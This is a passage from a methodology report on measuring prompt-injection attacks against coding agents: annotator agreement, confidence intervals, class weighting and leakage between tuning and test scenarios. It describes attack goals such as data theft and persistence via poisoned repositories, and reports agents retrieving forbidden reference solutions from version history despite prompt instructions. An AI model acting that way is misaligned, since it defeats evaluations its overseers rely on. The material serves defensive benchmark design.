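The carrier is usually obvious from the file name, but identifying goals and harms takes judgement. A threat class is useful to other people only if they can recognise it too.

The usual check is to have two people label the same scenarios independently, using written definitions and without knowing which attacks succeeded. Cohen's kappa then measures how far they agree beyond what chance would produce:

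κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is calculated from how often each annotator uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. After the first round, the annotators discuss their disagreements and sharpen the definitions. They then label a fresh sample, because relabelling the old one would mostly test whether they remember the discussion. Two classes they keep confusing should probably be merged.

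Zhu and colleagues had two annotators check outcome labels, and the same method works for threat classes. The annotators read 192 records of agent runs and decided whether the agent had warned its user. Kappa was 0.86, and the annotators agreed on 97.2% of the 177 records where both had a clear initial view. That percentage excludes the 15 records that at least one annotator found ambiguous, which were presumably the hardest.

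The team then compared a judge model with the annotators' agreed answers. Both found 20 warnings, so the overall rates matched, but the model had missed three real warnings and reported three false ones. If the missed warnings all came from one class and the false ones from another, both class rates would be wrong despite the correct total.

Kappa can be near zero despite high agreement when almost every case has the same label. Suppose two annotators check 100 scenarios for a rare property and each finds it in two, with no overlap. They agree on 96 of the 100, but chance agreement is also about 96%, so kappa is roughly zero. Something similar probably happened in CIPR's annotation of users' prompts, where a model scored some prompts twice. Kappa for "contradiction" was 0.0000, and nearly all groups of prompts had an average score at or close to the minimum. Kappa should therefore appear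 beside the raw agreement and the label counts.

Labelling errors distort success rates most in small classes. If six attacks succeed in a class of ten scenarios, the success rate is 60%. If an annotator wrongly adds six scenarios from a much larger class, and none of those attacks succeeds, the small class's rate drops to 38%, while the larger class's rate hardly changes.

Some scenarios have two correct labels. In November 2026, the vulnerability database of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, listed a flaw in Amazon's coding agent Kiro Web under both CWE-1427 and CWE-78, the entry for injecting operating-system commands. Both apply because crafted content misled the model, which let an outsider run commands.

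A builder can count a scenario that fits several threat classes in each of them, provided readers know that the classes overlap and that their counts can't be summed to get the number of scenarios. A weighted total must count each scenario exactly once, so each scenario needs a main label chosen by a rule written in advance. One workable rule is to label each scenario by the outcome that the oracle checks. If the oracle checks for a stolen secret, the scenario belongs to data theft, even if the payload would also have installed a startup script.

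### Two averages from one set of results

The following benchmark is invented. It has 300 scenarios, divided by Maloyan and Namiot's five attacker objectives.

| Attacker's goal | Scenarios | Successful attacks | Success rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft | 120 | 3 | 2.5% | 0.9% to 7.1% |
| Code injection | 80 | 4 | 5.0% | 2.0% to 12.2% |
| Denial of service | 60 | 6 | 10.0% | 4.7% to 20.1% |
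| Privilege escalation | 30 | 9 | 30.0% | 16.7% to 47.9% |
| Persistence | 10 | 6 | 60.0% | 31.3% to 83.2% |

Pooling all the scenarios gives 28 successes in 300, or 9.3%. Averaging the five class rates gives 21.5%. Both calculations are correct, but the pooled rate gives data theft twelve times the weight of persistence because the builders wrote twelve times as many scenarios for it. If they added 90 persistence scenarios with the same 60% success rate, the pooled rate would rise to 21.0% even though the agent hadn't changed.

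Statisticians call a total built from separate classes a stratified estimate. Write W_h for the weight of class h, with all the weights adding up to 1, p_h for its success rate and n_h for its number of scenarios. Then:

Estimated rate = sum over classes of W_h × p_h

Variance = sum over classes of W_h² × p_h(1 − p_h) ÷ n_h

The standard error is the square root of the variance, and a rough 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate. With equal weights of 0.2, the estimate is 21.5% and the standard error is 3.6 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 14% to 29%. The ten persistence scenarios account for 72% of the variance but make up only 3% of the collection.

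The rough interval fails for small classes and for rates near 0% or 100%. An agent that resists every attack would get an interval from 0% to 0%, as if a dozen trials had proved it invulnerable. The Wilson interval avoids this by collecting all the true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95%

For persistence, this gives 31% to 83%. The data can't tell us whether these attacks usually fail or nearly always succeed.

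### How many scenarios each class should get

A benchmark builder can divide a fixed number of scenarios among the classes in three standard ways. Proportional allocation gives each class a share equal to its weight. Equal allocation gives every class the same number. Neyman allocation makes n_h, the number of scenarios in class h, proportional to W_h × √(p_h(1 − p_h)), where W_h is the class's weight and p_h is the probability of the measured outcome. A class therefore gets more scenarios when its weight is larger or its outcomes are harder to predict. For a given total, Neyman allocation minimizes the variance of the weighted estimate.

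Suppose the right weights for the invented benchmark are the shares in the table, from 40% for data theft to 3.3% for persistence. The current class sizes are then the proportional allocation. All errors below are standard errors in percentage points.

| Allocation of 300 scenarios | Class sizes, in the order above | Error of the weighted total | Error of the class average | Error of the persistence rate |
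|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 120, 80, 60, 30, 10 | 1.5 | 3.6 | 15.5 |
| Equal | 60 each | 1.5 | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| Neyman | 77, 72, 74, 57, 20 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 11.0 |

Equal allocation cuts the error for persistence by more than half and makes little difference to the error in the weighted total. A builder can still apply any weights to the classes afterwards. Equal allocation therefore seems the best default for a benchmark that reports each class, unless some classes are so minor that nobody would look at their separate rates.

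Neyman allocation also needs an estimate of each class's success rate before the test. A pilot run can provide these estimates, but they describe the agent in the pilot, and the next agent may fail in different classes. If a pilot records no successes in a class, the formula assigns that class no scenarios, so anyone using it should set a minimum class size.

Equal allocation does mean writing 50 more persistence scenarios, and these have to be new seeds, not variants of the existing ten.

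### Who chooses the weights

The headline figure depends on the weights given to each attack goal. Suppose one company expects 70% of attacks to aim at data theft, 10% each at code injection and denial of service, and 5% each at the other two goals. Its weighted rate in the invented benchmark is 7.8%. A second company assigns 30% to persistence, 10% to denial of service and 20% to each of the rest, so its weighted rate is 26.5%. The two companies could reasonably disagree about whether the same agent is safe enough, even though they have the same test results.

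Weights for threat classes can come from incident records or expert judgement. Incident records are incomplete because they omit successful attacks that nobody notices, and real attacks on coding agents are still rare. Experts may rank a danger highly because it could become serious, even if it seldom happens now.

OWASP combined the community's ranking with incident data for its 2026 list. OWASP (2026) reports that it tested the ranking against thousands of real incidents. The two didn't always agree. Prompt injection kept first place despite relatively few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Weights based only on incidents would presumably have put it lower. Neither ranking supplies numerical weights, because first place could mean 15% of the risk or 60%.

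Weighting by damage turns the total from a success rate into an index of expected loss. For example, a stolen production key might count a hundred times as much as a stalled build. A security officer may well want such an index, but it should not be reported as a success rate.

The builder of a public benchmark can't know every user's situation, so they should publish the counts for each class, fix the default weights before running any agent, and let readers substitute their own weights. Someone who chooses the weights after seeing the results can set this agent's score anywhere from 2.5% to 60%.

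### How many attacks a comparison needs

A serious weakness can go undetected in a small class. If an agent resists all 12 attacks in a class, its true failure rate could still be about 22%, because an agent with that rate would resist 12 independent attacks about one time in twenty. The two-sided Wilson interval gives a slightly higher limit, 24%. To rule out a rate above 5% with the same one-in-twenty risk, the agent must resist 59 attacks without a failure, and to rule out a rate above 1% it must resist 299.

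Comparing two systems takes more data than many benchmarks have. Power is the probability that a test will detect a real difference of a given size, and researchers often aim for 80%. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, calculates that detecting a fall in attack success from 60% to 35% requires 62 attack scenarios per condition. The standard formula, for a two-sided test at the 5% level, reproduces this figure:

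n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p̄ is their average. The required number of scenarios grows quickly as attacks succeed less often. Detecting a drop from 60% to 30% takes 42 scenarios per condition, while detecting a drop from 10% to 5% takes about 435.

Shaw's own benchmark had 43 attacks. One succeeded against the undefended frontier model, and none succeeded when a guard restricted the agent's tools to those the request seemed to need. The Wilson intervals for the attack success rate were 0.4% to 12.1% without the guard and 0% to 8.2% with it. Shaw concludes that the test was too small to choose between defences, and that any apparent winner would have reflected noise. This conclusion is right, and it probably applies to many single-class comparisons in larger benchmarks, where the class may have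 only 20 or 30 attacks.

### Runs that share a repository

All these formulas assume that the scenarios are independent. Runs in the same repository share its build system, tests and layout, so they tend to succeed or fail together. The design effect measures how much this inflates the variance:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of runs per repository and r is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs in the same repository. The runs are effectively independent if r is 0, while if r is 1, every run after the first in a repository adds no information.

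CIPR has about 480 runs per task, or about 24 for each of its 20 repositories. For the task of running the tests, Zhu and colleagues report an attack success rate of 45.5%, with an interval from 41.1% to 50.0%. Neither this interval nor the standard errors in their regression account for runs sharing the same repository.

The paper doesn't report r. Assuming r = 0.05 gives a design effect of 1 + 23 × 0.05 = 2.15. The interval widens by the square root of 2.15, to about 6.5 points either side, and the 480 runs carry as much information as 223 independent ones. This interval is still slightly too narrow, because the usual multiplier of 1.96 assumes many groups and there are only 20 repositories.

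The true r could be a good deal higher. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calculates standard errors for 2,500 mathematics questions, made up of 250 problems that each appear in several languages. Allowing for the shared problems made the standard error 1.88 times as large, which implies an r of about 0.28. If runs in a CIPR repository were as alike as translations of one problem, the interval would extend about 12 points either side of the estimate. On a reading test with many questions per passage, allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error.

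Many evaluations seem to ignore this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. Correct confidence intervals would then be 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

A builder can estimate the uncertainty without guessing r. Miller's clustered standard error is calculated from the scores, with an added term that grows when results from the same group deviate from the average in the same direction. A builder can also resample whole groups, as *A Calibrated Instrument* does with paraphrases of a question. For CIPR, a program would draw 20 repositories at random with replacement, keep all the runs from each one drawn and recalculate the success rate. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results would form the interval. *evalci* (2026), a Python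 library, provides clustered standard errors and power calculations.

Repeating each scenario reduces the variance of the average score less than adding new scenarios does. In Miller's example, the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Sampling four answers per question instead of one cuts the variance by half, and no number of repetitions can cut it by more than two thirds. Using four times as many independent questions would cut it by three quarters. Repetition helps even less when agents behave the same way in nearly every run, as Bagmar and Saraf often found.

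### Comparisons within repositories and across many classes

Shared repositories can make a comparison more precise. If two agents face the same attacks in the same projects, an unusually easy project raises both success rates and mostly cancels out of the difference. Miller gives the standard error of such a paired difference as:

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation)

SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two scores. If they are equal and the correlation is 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example puts the saving at a third, but the formula gives a half.)

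Testing two guards on the same attacks can change whether the difference between them is statistically significant. Suppose 20 of 100 attacks get past guard A and 10 of 100 get past guard B. If each guard faced a separate set of attacks, the difference is inconclusive, with a p-value of about 0.07. If both faced the same 100 attacks and every attack that got past B also got past A, their results differ on ten attacks, all of which B stopped. If the guards were equally good, the probability of a split this lopsided would be about 0.002. A benchmark should therefore publish each guard's result on every scenario, since readers can't match the results attack by attack from two percentages.

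*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) uses a single statistical model to compare more than two agents. The model estimates an effect for each agent and treats questions and groups of questions as random draws. Miller's paired and clustered formulas for comparing two language models are special cases.

Pairing doesn't remove every effect of the repository. One project's tests may be easy to poison while its build file is hard, so the difference between two tasks will vary from project to project. CIPR's main finding about tasks still holds. The gap between running tests and fixing bugs is about 37 points, and the margin of error at an r of 0.05 is only about 7.5 points, even without adjusting for pairing.

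Reporting by class also makes false differences more likely. Comparing two equally good guards in five independent classes, each at the 5% significance level, gives about a 23% chance of finding at least one false difference. With twenty classes, the chance is 64%.

Shaw handles this with the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With five tests, the smallest has to be below 0.05 ÷ 5 = 0.01, the next below 0.05 ÷ 4 = 0.0125, and so on until one fails. If the p-values are 0.004, 0.012, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40, four are below 0.05, but only the first two remain significant, because 0.02 is above the third limit of 0.0167. The correction reduces statistical power, which is a reason to name one or two main comparisons in advance and treat the rest as hypotheses for a later test.

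Holm's correction changes one of CIPR's results. Zhu and colleagues compared three styles of request with neutral wording, and only the terse style differed significantly (p = 0.036). The correction requires the smallest of three p-values to be below 0.0167, so this difference is no longer significant.

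## Keeping tuning scenarios apart from test scenarios

A confidence interval accounts for chance in which attacks the builders wrote, but not for leakage, which is any path by which information about the test scenarios reaches the system under test or the people tuning it. None of the six collections compared earlier appears to supply a split between tuning and test scenarios, so a team that tunes on one of them has to find and close these paths itself.

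### How information leaks

Tuning and test scenarios most obviously overlap through near-duplicate wording. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports that 70.1% of the rows in a random test split began with the same 50 characters as some training row. Removing exact copies still leaves many near-duplicates. *SoK* (2026), which pools published injection datasets, removed 423,876 exact duplicates from 868,374 records, but it compared text byte for byte, so two copies that differed by a single space both stayed in. The remaining 444,498 attack instructions yielded only 63,529 distinct templates.

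A template is a fixed wording with a gap for the payload. Two scenarios can ask for completely different commands and still use the same template. All 314 payloads in AIShellJack share one, so any split of that collection puts the template in both the tuning and test sets.

Scenarios can also share a repository, including its build file, test command and layout. A team that tunes a guard on ten attacks in one project may end up with rules that are specific to that project, such as a list of the commands its build normally runs. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of a standard archive of time-series data, describes the same problem with recordings from one person or device, where a model can pass the test by recognising the source instead of the class.

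Shared payload goals are harder to notice because the attack texts may look nothing alike. If every attack in both the tuning and test sets tries to send a secret to an outside server, a guard that blocks outgoing requests will pass even if it can't stop an attack that deletes files. All attacks in CIPR have this one goal, so no split of CIPR can test a guard against a new goal.

When one model writes every scenario, the same company names and stock phrases recur in both the tuning and test sets. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) found a similar problem in automatically tuned harnesses. The same artefact occurred in the search, validation and test sets, so a gain on held-out questions could come from the artefact rather than from better reasoning. Moving scenarios between the sets can't fix this, so the builder needs some scenarios from another model or from people.

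Public scenarios can enter a model's pretraining data. According to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), paraphrases, translations and discussions of test items get in too, and filters that look for matching word sequences miss many of them. A fresh benchmark may not expose this contamination either. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of language models, some versions of which were deliberately trained on benchmark test sets. Their scores also rose on some benchmarks left out of that training, in one case by 17 points.

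*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) advises treating a score on a public benchmark as an upper bound, since a model newer than the benchmark may be recalling the answers. An attack success rate is more like a lower bound, because a model that remembers the published attacks will probably resist them better than new ones.

### Repeated looks at the test score

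When developers choose the version of a guard with the highest test score, that score tends to overstate how well the guard works, as the earlier example of 20 versions showed. The bias can grow when they also use each score to decide what to change next.

The possible damage depends on how much the feedback reveals. Suppose all of it would fit into b bits, or b yes-or-no answers. The team could then arrive at no more than 2 to the power of b different guards. For n independent scenarios, with 95% confidence, the final guard's true attack success rate exceeds its test score by at most:

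√[(b × ln 2 + ln 20) ÷ 2n]

With 100 attacks and no earlier looks, the limit is 12 percentage points. After 20 looks that return only "pass" or "fail", it is 29 points. If each of the 20 looks instead returns the exact number of successful attacks, which takes about 6.7 bits, it is 69 points. Even a single look that returns the result for every scenario reveals up to 100 bits and raises the limit to 60 points.

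These are worst cases, in which the team exploits the feedback as cleverly as possible. Experience with image recognition is more reassuring. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reports that when researchers rebuilt the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which the field had reused for years, accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet. The drops occurred largely because the new images differed slightly from the old ones, not because of the reuse. The paper adds that tuning on the test set is common practice, but that no earlier study had isolated the effect when every competitor does it.

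This reassurance applies only partly to attack benchmarks. Those image test sets have at least 10,000 items each, while an attack benchmark may have a few hundred. According to *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), reuse also does less harm when each question has many possible answers, but an attack has only two outcomes, success or failure.

Automated tuning makes it easy to check validation results many times. In *VERSE* (2026), a program that rewrites an agent's harness receives its validation accuracy after every round, along with the names of the tasks that its last edit fixed or broke. The paper warns that validation accuracy can therefore overstate test accuracy. In 115 of the 162 runs of such programs in *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), the final test score was below the best validation score from the run. Differences between the two sets of tasks may explain some of that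 gap, as the paper acknowledges, but the best validation score is still too optimistic to report.

### AgentDrift: leakage in generated data

In *AgentDrift*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) measured several of these paths in their own dataset of 12,536 synthetic records of agents using tools, 2,600 of them in coding. Labels mark where an injection enters and which of the agent's steps serve the attacker. Developers can use the records to train and test detectors, but not to attack a live agent. One model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, wrote all the records.

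The default split has 8,775 training, 1,880 validation and 1,881 test records, stratified so that each category and domain makes up the same proportion of each set. But the records come from only 250 task templates, and every template appears in all three sets.

The attacks are repetitive in ways that a search for duplicates would miss. Of the 7,036 injected texts, 99.7% are unique, but 28.9% name an address at the same invented internet domain and 25.0% contain the same four-word phrase. The harmless records that are meant to look suspicious are just as repetitive, with 75.3% mentioning $5,000. Pinjari and Saint-Germain attribute this to the single worked example in each generation prompt and to the model's tendency to reuse a pattern.

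Attacks with different goals also led to similar behaviour. For each attack, the generator received one of six goals at random. The agent addressed something to an outside recipient in 57% of the data-theft attacks, but also in 47% to 54% of the attacks with each of the other five goals, where this should have been rare or absent. A builder who held out one of those five goals as "new" would therefore be testing detectors largely on behaviour already present in the tuning data.

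The worst leak came from the fictional users. Each record names a user, an employer and some contacts. The generation jobs ran in parallel, and in four of the five domains most of them generated their own users, so most users appear in only one category of record. Pinjari and Saint-Germain wrote a lookup that finds the same user in the training data and returns that user's most common category. It distinguished attacked records from the rest with 86.1% accuracy, compared with 55.8% for always answering "no attack". Its accuracy was 96.2% in coding but only 47.7% in email, where all the jobs shared the same set of users.

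Their simple classifier, which used signs of an attack such as outside recipients and suspicious keywords, was right about 73% of the time, judging by the published counts, so those signs were less useful than the user's name.

They recommend replacing names with placeholders or keeping each fictional user on one side of the split. *DriftNet* (2026) reports that the dataset now also has a split by task template, with 9,081 training, 1,733 validation and 1,722 test records. This stops a detector from recognising the task, but the same user can still appear on both sides with different tasks.

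### A splitting procedure

The builder first records each scenario's seed, repository, template, payload source, author and generator model, then decides which of these the final claim has to generalise over. A claim about unseen repositories requires tuning and test sets that share no repositories, and a claim about new attack wording requires sets that share no templates. Keeping together all scenarios that share any property usually fails, because a single author or generator model would link the whole collection into one group that cannot be split.

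Next, a program links any two scenarios that share one of the chosen properties and finds the connected groups. Suppose scenarios A and B use the same repository, and B and C use the same template. A and C share none of the chosen properties, but all three must stay together because separating them would put the repository or the template on both sides of the split. Variants always stay with their seed.

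Whole groups then go to the tuning set or the test set. To keep the threat classes balanced, the program looks for the assignment that minimises the total imbalance:

Imbalance = sum over classes of |test scenarios in the class − target number| ÷ all scenarios in the class

A computer can try every assignment when there are only a dozen groups. If there are hundreds, it can place the largest groups first and then keep swapping groups while this reduces the imbalance, or it can use an optimisation program.

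The recorded links will miss some relationships, so the builder should also compare the texts of the tuning and test scenarios. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) first standardised the characters and collapsed repeated spaces, but kept punctuation and common words because these can help to identify an attack. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a collection of phishing websites, had no record of which sites came from the same ready-made kit. Its builders dropped any test page that was too similar to a training page. They found these pages with locality-sensitive hashing, which groups similar items so that a program needn't compare every pair. An attack benchmark with 240 tuning and 60 test scenarios has only 14,400 pairs, so a program can compare them all. Dropping cases would also shrink an already small benchmark, so it is better to add the missing link and assign the groups again.

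A person should read the closest pairs, because a paraphrase or translation may share few words with the original. The labels in *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* are useful for relationships that nobody can check. The paper marks each split as leaking, clean or unknown, so missing information doesn't count as evidence of a clean split.

The last step is to freeze the split before testing any system. The builder saves the list of scenarios on each side and publishes a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. The hash should also cover the payloads, the repository snapshots and the oracle, since changing any of them changes the test. Anyone who receives the files later can confirm that nobody moved a difficult case after seeing the results.

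Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, also assigned programs by hash, combining each program's file path and specification with a fixed extra string. Anyone can reproduce this split, and adding programs later doesn't move the old ones. But the method doesn't balance the two sides, and 16.5% of the programs went to testing instead of the target 20%. The paper says that near-duplicates stay on the same side, but the hash includes the file path, and each of the 782 programs ended up in its own group. Two nearly identical programs in different files could therefore land on opposite sides.

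After the split, builders can still add variants of test scenarios, as long as they don't count them as new cases. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for injection detectors, reuses text from its test set in 2,693 altered or resampled items. It labels them as such and leaves them out of its count of 40,479 unique prompts.

### When groups and classes conflict

Keeping groups whole can make it impossible to divide a class evenly. In the invented 300-scenario benchmark, the rarest class, persistence, has ten scenarios. Suppose seven come from one repository and three from another. If each repository must stay on one side of the split, the test set can contain only zero, three, seven or ten persistence scenarios.

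None of these options is good. If an agent resists all the persistence attacks in the test, the upper end of the Wilson interval for its failure rate is 56% with three scenarios, 35% with seven and 28% with ten. These figures are too low, because scenarios from one project aren't independent. Putting all ten in the test set gives the tightest interval, but then the team can't tune on persistence, and the result measures how the guard handles an unfamiliar class. The remedy is to write persistence scenarios in more repositories. Until then, the builder should report the class as too small to measure and keep the repositories whole, because splitting one to make the division even would bring the leak back.

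*AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds secure-coding tasks from past vulnerability fixes and uses a program to solve a larger version of this problem. Each task is labelled with one or more types of weakness. The test set of JavaScript and TypeScript tasks had to cover all 72 labels and share no repositories with the training set. The program chose which repositories to hold out so that the test set was as small as possible and, among equally small sets, had the fewest tasks from before 2026. The resulting set has 82 tasks, 69 of them from 2026, and the program proved that no smaller set meets both requirements.

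This solution suits a project that wants to keep most of its tasks for training. It is less suitable for measuring each class, because 82 tasks spread over 72 labels leave many labels with very few tasks. A benchmark builder could use the same method with a different goal, such as at least 30 test scenarios in every class. The program would find such a split or show that none exists.

A very large repository can also unbalance the split if it is kept whole. In a collection of 500 tasks that Ma and colleagues used, one project supplies 231, so they divided that project and kept the other eleven whole. Of the 109 held-out tasks, 47 come from the divided project and 62 from six projects that the model never trained on. This compromise is reasonable if results for the two groups appear separately, because only the 62 are evidence about unfamiliar projects.

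### Collections that cross every factor

Some collections have no clean split at all. Suppose a benchmark plants six families of attack in each of 20 repositories, which makes 120 combinations, or cells. Every repository shares all six families with every other, so linking scenarios by repository and family joins the whole collection into one group. The builder can instead hold out five repositories and two attack families:

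| | 4 familiar attack families | 2 new attack families |
|---|---|---|
| 15 familiar repositories | 60 cells for tuning | 30 cells, half new |
| 5 new repositories | 20 cells, half new | 10 cells, wholly new |

Of the 120 cells, 60 are available for tuning, and only 10 combine a held-out repository with a held-out attack family. The other 50 contain one or the other, so they don't belong in the tuning set, but they are useful as separate tests. If a guard does well on held-out repositories and badly on held-out attack families, its developers know that it has learned particular attacks. A single score for all 60 held-out cells would hide this.

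*The Model's Tell* (2026) uses such a design to test detectors of attacks that try to extract confidential text from a model. Its four test sets combine familiar texts with familiar attack templates, new texts with familiar templates, familiar texts with new templates, and, in the strictest set, new texts with new templates. A coding benchmark should likewise hold out some scenarios from the 60 familiar cells to provide a baseline for the other three results.

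The number of test runs that are new in every respect shrinks quickly as more factors are held out. In the 1,920 runs that Zhu and colleagues planned for CIPR, holding out five of the 20 repositories, one of the four tasks, one of the four styles and one of the two planting methods would leave 405 runs for tuning and only 15 that are new on all four factors. AgentDrift has the same problem by accident. Its 2,600 coding records combine 50 tasks with 271 fictional users, so linking records that share a task or a user would almost certainly produce one large group. Holding out 15% of the tasks and 15% of the users across the whole dataset would leave about 280 of the 12,536 records with both a new task and a new user.

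With only two new families, the result also depends heavily on which two the builder picked. A team can repeat the experiment with other pairs only if it trains its guard automatically and retrains it from scratch each time, because people who write rules by hand will remember the attacks from the previous round.

### HarmBench's separate judges

In *HarmBench*, an early benchmark with explicit rules for separating tuning from test scenarios, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) tested refusals rather than injections. They collected 510 harmful behaviours that a user might request and divided them into 100 for validation and 410 for testing. They sampled across combinations of subject and format, then adjusted the numbers by hand. Their rules forbid tuning attacks or defences on the test behaviours or on any behaviour with the same meaning, which in principle includes paraphrases.

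HarmBench supplies one scoring model for development and another for the final test, built on different base models. Attack methods often generate many attempts and use a model to check which ones worked. If the same model later scores the results, an attack can get a high score by exploiting that model's mistakes.

The development and test judges are only partly separate. The development judge was trained on half of the examples used to train the test judge. In a comparison with human labels, the development judge made 51 errors and the test judge made 41, with 26 errors common to both. Mazeika and colleagues consider the two judges distinct enough, but an attack tuned to fool the development judge could benefit from nearly two thirds of the test judge's known errors. A coding benchmark can often avoid this problem by using a program as its oracle, as CIPR does for attack success. If it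 needs a judge model, it should use a different one for the final test and have people check a sample of the verdicts.

### Rules on access to the test

An agent can find the answers during a run. Wang and colleagues tested 26 combinations of agent and model on SusVibes, with the projects' version history in place and network access on. Although the prompt forbade looking up the original solution, agents retrieved it in 16% of 5,174 runs, and one model did so in 40% of its runs. Most found it in the version history, and some in installed copies of the same software. For AuraForge, the team removed the history and the installed copies, blocked downloads, and added the security tests only after the agent had finished.

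*Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) relies more on detection. It bans web access and two commands that show a project's history. Where it can't disable the commands, it searches each run's record and counts the run as failed if either command appears. This is easier to set up, but a search for two commands would miss an installed copy of the solution.

In an attack benchmark, the equivalent risk is that the agent finds the list of payloads or the oracle's code. Counting such a run as a failure would be ambiguous, because a failed attack is a good result for the defender. It is clearer to mark the run invalid, repeat it, and report how many runs were invalid. Deleting the version history also removes a possible attack route, since an attacker can write commit messages. To test that route, a builder can give the repository an artificial history that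 doesn't contain the solution.

Access to the test set also needs rules. One person or team outside the tuning group should hold the test set and log every run, including abandoned ones. A reasonable default is to test each released version once and give the developers only the overall result and the rate for each threat class. If the developers need to see individual failures to fix them, those scenarios move to the tuning set, and someone has to write replacements.

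### Public and private test sets

A public test set lets anyone rerun the attacks, find mistakes in the oracle and check that the scenarios are labeled correctly. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) attributes much of the influence of well-known benchmarks to their openness. But it also says that once people watch a benchmark closely, they adjust prompts and settings until the score improves, so it argues for a sealed exam.

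A private set prevents most of this, but outsiders then have to trust its owner. They can't tell whether a guard failed because of a clever attack or a broken test. Secrecy is also imperfect, because testing a model hosted by a company means sending it the scenarios. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark with a private test set, points out that developers can sometimes detect contamination after a leak but can't undo it.

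*Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) lists several intermediate levels of access, including public data without labels and private data that academic researchers can request. Withholding labels does little to protect an attack benchmark, because a developer who reads a scenario can usually spot the payload. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) proposes releasing test data in an encoded form that models can process but not learn from. This seems hard to apply to coding agents, which have to open real files and run real commands.

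According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), benchmarks commonly offer a public set for quick experiments and keep a private one to prevent contamination. This arrangement suits attack benchmarks well. The builder can publish the tuning set, the harness and the oracle's code so that outsiders can check the method, and can also publish a hash of the private test set. When a new test set replaces the old one, the builder publishes the old scenarios, and anyone can then check them against the hash and look for errors in the earlier results.

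## Experiments that compare splitting rules on the same data

A strict split takes effort and leaves fewer scenarios for tuning, so it helps to know how much it changes the result. Researchers can measure this by scoring one system on the same data under several splitting rules. The studies that do this, or something close to it, test detectors of malicious prompts or insecure code. None tests a coding agent in a poisoned repository, so their results apply more directly to detectors than to agents.

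A common weakness of these comparisons is that a new splitting rule usually changes the test cases as well as the training data. The new test cases may be harder for reasons unrelated to leakage. Ideally, an experiment would keep the test cases the same and change only the training data.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The attacks include harmful requests, jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to ignore its safety rules) and instructions hidden in emails, code and tool output. The detector for these attacks is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activations as the model processes a prompt.

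Fomin first used ordinary cross-validation, which divides the prompts at random into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used for testing. Training and test prompts therefore come from the same datasets. Fomin then used leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, which trains the classifier on every dataset except one and tests it on the one left out. Two datasets with the same system prompt counted as one, so there were 17 rounds.

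The main measure is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, AUC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 when whole datasets were left out, so the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. For three other models, AUC fell by about 0.08 to 0.17. The true drops for those three may be slightly larger, because Fomin chose which layer of each model to read based on leave-one-dataset-out accuracy.

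Part of the drop may come from how the overall AUC is calculated. Each of the 17 rounds trains a new classifier, and the calculation ranks all their scores together, even though a score of 0.7 may not mean the same thing in every round. Accuracy calculated separately for each dataset avoids this mixing. Six datasets have official test sets, and accuracy on these was 1.2 to 25.4 percentage points higher when the classifier had trained on other prompts from the same dataset. For Mosscap, a collection of password-extraction attempts, accuracy was 99.5% with such training and 79.4% without it. The two figures for each dataset come from different samples, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of 20 points.

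Cross-validation also did not show which attacks a detector would miss. When Fomin trained detectors without InjecAgent, a dataset of attacks hidden in tool output, the one based on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of that dataset's attacks and the one based on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. Both had cross-validation AUCs above 0.99.

### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

These drops may occur because a classifier learns to recognise where a prompt came from. This shortcut is easiest when a dataset contains only one class. Of Fomin's 17 datasets, six contain only attacks and five only harmless prompts. The Enron dataset, for instance, consists of harmless business emails, so a classifier that recognises their format can label them all correctly without learning anything about attacks.

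The classifier's accuracy on Enron emails was 99.2% when it had trained on some of them and 82.6% when it had trained on none. Most of the other emails in the benchmark contain attacks, so the classifier probably learned to associate the email format with attacks.

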